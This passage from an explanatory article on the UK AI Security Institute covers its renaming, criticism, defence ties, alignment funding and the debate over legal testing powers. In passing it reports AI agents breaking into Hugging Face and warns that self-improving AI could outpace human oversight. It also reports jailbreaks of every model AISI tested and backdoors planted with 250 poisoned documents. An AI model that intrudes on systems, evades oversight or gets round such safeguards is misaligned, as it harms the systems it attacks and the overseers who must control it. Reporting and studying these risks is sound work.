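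Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought AISI was too concerned with danger under either name. She wanted the government to create an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. According to ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she thought this would do more for progress than a stronger focus on narrow risks. Ministers had separated the two jobs in 2023, when they kept the taskforce's work on using AI in the department and gave its work on risks to the new institute. Combining them would have put AISI in the awkward position of promoting the products it was testing.

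### Closeness to defence

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was worried about the partnership with Dstl. She saw it as part of a wider move by governments and AI companies to use frontier models in defence, and argued that the models were not secure enough for that.

Khlaaf's argument has two parts. The first is that frontier AI models have flaws that nobody could easily patch, so a government that rushed them into defence might damage national security. If an army trained a model on secret reports so that its analysts could ask questions about them, the model might memorise parts of the reports, and an enemy who gained access could get it to repeat them. An enemy might also be able to exploit weaknesses in the model to disrupt the system around it.

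Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these risks, but feared that officials would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security and approve systems before they were ready. She wanted independent testers with no industry partnerships.

Later evidence supports her view of the models. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every model it has tested, and it found with Anthropic and others that 250 malicious documents could be enough to plant a backdoor. Neither result came from a military system, which may be better protected, but both are good reasons for caution.

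Her fear about approval is harder to check. The government said Dstl and AISI would assess the risks of frontier AI, which is different from putting it to military use. AISI has also refused since 2023 to declare any system safe, so it does not issue the kind of certificate she had in mind. A military official could still treat a good test result as a certificate. No public record shows this happening, but a decision about a weapon or an intelligence system would probably be secret.

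AISI does not meet her standard of independence. It needs the developers' permission to test their models, and on the day of the renaming its parent department published an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models in public services. AISI's willingness to publish flaws in the developers' products counts in its favour, but it is not insulated from them, because its access depends on good relations with them.

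### Following Washington

Several critics in February 2025 thought the new name would damage Britain's standing abroad. Birtwistle linked it to the refusal to sign the Paris declaration and said Britain seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Dudfield thought the renaming undermined the country's ability to lead the international discussion. Meyer believed Britain was falling into line with Trump, which Downing Street denied when reporters asked about Paris.

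Britain renamed its institute before the United States had chosen a new name for its own, so it can't have been copying the American name. The table shows what happened to the three best-known bodies with "AI safety institute" in their names.

| Body | Original name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (by November 2026) |
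| Network of national institutes | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

The British government could still have guessed what Washington wanted, since members of Congress were already looking for a new name for the American institute. For the same reason, the Americans would probably have dropped "safety" without Britain's example. Britain may have had more influence on the network. The network's old name did not describe its members very well once two of the leading ones had dropped "safety". The members chose neither Britain's word nor the American ones for the new name, which suggests that "security" had little appeal as a replacement.

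The word "safety" remained in use outside the institute's name. Australia set up an AI Safety Institute, and AISI announced a closer partnership with it in May 2026. The next month, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on "advanced AI safety and security".

AISI's own standing seems to have improved, and other governments appear to have cared more about what it could do than about its name. After AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then the Technology Secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She planned to work with France, Germany and Canada to gain more influence over a technology that America and China dominate. The Indian Express reported in May that even the Trump administration was considering rules that resembled the British approach to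 vetting models.

By the end of 2026 Britain's position on AI safety clearly differed from Washington's. 10 Downing Street announced that Andy Burnham planned to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and he offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Trump had posted in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. If the renaming was a step towards the American position, later ministers did not feel bound by it. This does not prove that Meyer was wrong about the motive in 2025, because Britain had a different prime minister by then and a summer of security incidents had changed the debate.

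### Attention to loss of control

Meyer also charged that AISI no longer appeared concerned with AI escaping human control. He asked Hogarth why, but had received no answer when his article appeared. Kyle said in Munich that AISI's scientists were still studying the problem, and its May 2025 research agenda covered it extensively.

AISI has also spent money on alignment research. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from a group of funders. By June 2026 the project had awarded about £27 million, or roughly £450,000 a team. That total equals about two-fifths of AISI's yearly budget, although AISI did not provide all of it. The other backers include AI companies, whose money pays for more research but does not help AISI meet Khlaaf's standard of independence.

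Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned AISI against becoming a research funder because choosing projects and judging results requires expert knowledge and would take up its technical staff's time. Alignment may still be a good subject for grants. Much of it is mathematics or small-scale experiments that university researchers can do without secret information, so an hour AISI's staff spend on grants may produce more research than an hour spent doing the research themselves.

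The clearest evidence against Meyer's charge is a four-page letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote on 29 November 2026 to Burnham, who quoted it to MPs. The directors warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and the directors thought the prospect of removing people altogether "has come a lot closer in recent months".

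If AI does most of the research, each new model can speed up work on the next, but the people who check the models do not get faster at the same rate and might eventually approve systems they no longer understand. The letter said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also warned that signs of self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun, according to *British PM to create AI committee*, UA.News' summary of a Politico report.

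The directors described themselves as highly uncertain, and the evidence behind their warning is mixed. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* linked Burnham's remarks to AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling in less than five months. The finding shows how fast models were improving at one skill, but not that they were close to improving themselves without human help, which also requires choosing good research questions and noticing their own mistakes. The lack of evidence that safety techniques will work is a good reason to find out whether they do before building the systems, but it is not evidence that they will fail.

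The institute's letter to the Prime Minister warned about loss of control. Whether or not the warning proves correct, the letter suggests Meyer was mistaken to say the institute had lost interest in the subject. He may have been closer to the truth about ministers, whose 2025 press release left it out. Loss of control became a leading concern in Downing Street only under Burnham, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems and some Anthropic researchers had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Nobody can say whether ministers would have taken notice sooner if the institute had kept "safety" in its name.

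### Testing without legal powers

AISI needs a developer's permission to test a model before release and cannot order anyone to act on the results. Critics could have made this objection before the renaming, because the AI Safety Institute had no legal powers either.

Before taking office, Labour promised legislation in a manifesto that called for "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In December 2025, the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* complained that no bill had reached Parliament more than a year later. The same month, more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign group Control AI's call for stricter rules, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. DSIT replied that existing regulation already covered AI and could keep up with the technology.

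The pressure increased in summer 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A Commons committee asked ministers, in a letter that UK Parliament published, whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. ITPro's *Reports* noted that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters in August that he would consider a law requiring testing before release if it seemed likely to help. He said his priority was public safety and that he did not want to obsess over the mechanism.

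In October he went further and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had criticised the plans for incident reporting, also told ITPro that the government had offered no new regulatory power and no timetable. Her description of the October measures was accurate, and Burnham had still announced neither by early December. On 23 October, Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI was treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder.

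People who want a law have proposed different versions. The bill that ministers delayed in 2025 would reportedly have made companies submit their models to AISI for testing. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, and should press developers to reveal what data they train on. Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, wanted binding global rules requiring tests and an off switch for the most powerful models. The LabourList article proposed a ban on developing superintelligence (AI smarter than people), with AISI as the regulator enforcing it.

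The best argument for compulsory testing is that voluntary testing fails when it matters most, because a company that expects a bad result or is rushing to beat a competitor has the most reason to refuse. AISI found out how quickly it can lose access in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered questions about the decision by calling AISI the best-funded institute of its kind and mentioning its test of GPT-6 Astra. Money and skill are good reasons for a company to want AISI's help, but they don't guarantee access if the company or its government decides against it.

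Giving AISI legal powers could also do some damage. Developers give AISI unrestricted versions of their models and talk openly with its testers, perhaps partly because AISI cannot punish them. If it could block a release, developers might send lawyers to the meetings and hand over only what the law required. AISI would also have to follow formal procedures and defend its decisions in court, which would take staff away from research.

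Parliament could avoid some of this by separating the power to inspect from the power to punish. Britain already does so in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence to find the cause of a crash, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. AISI could have a legal right to test models before release, and a separate regulator could decide what to do about the results. AISI would then not have to judge companies as well as study their models, though companies would probably be less open than they are now because they would still have reason to fear a bad report.

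American control of the industry limits what any British law could achieve. A duty to share models with AISI could conflict with a request from the White House to hold them back. A developer might then release the model late in Britain or not at all, and British businesses would lose access along with AISI. An international agreement would reduce that risk, because a company could not avoid the rules by withholding a model from one country.

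Burnham's proposed compact might eventually provide one. One of its principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. AISI was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami. For the time being, Burnham was relying on companies to cooperate, and he did not explain what would happen if one refused.
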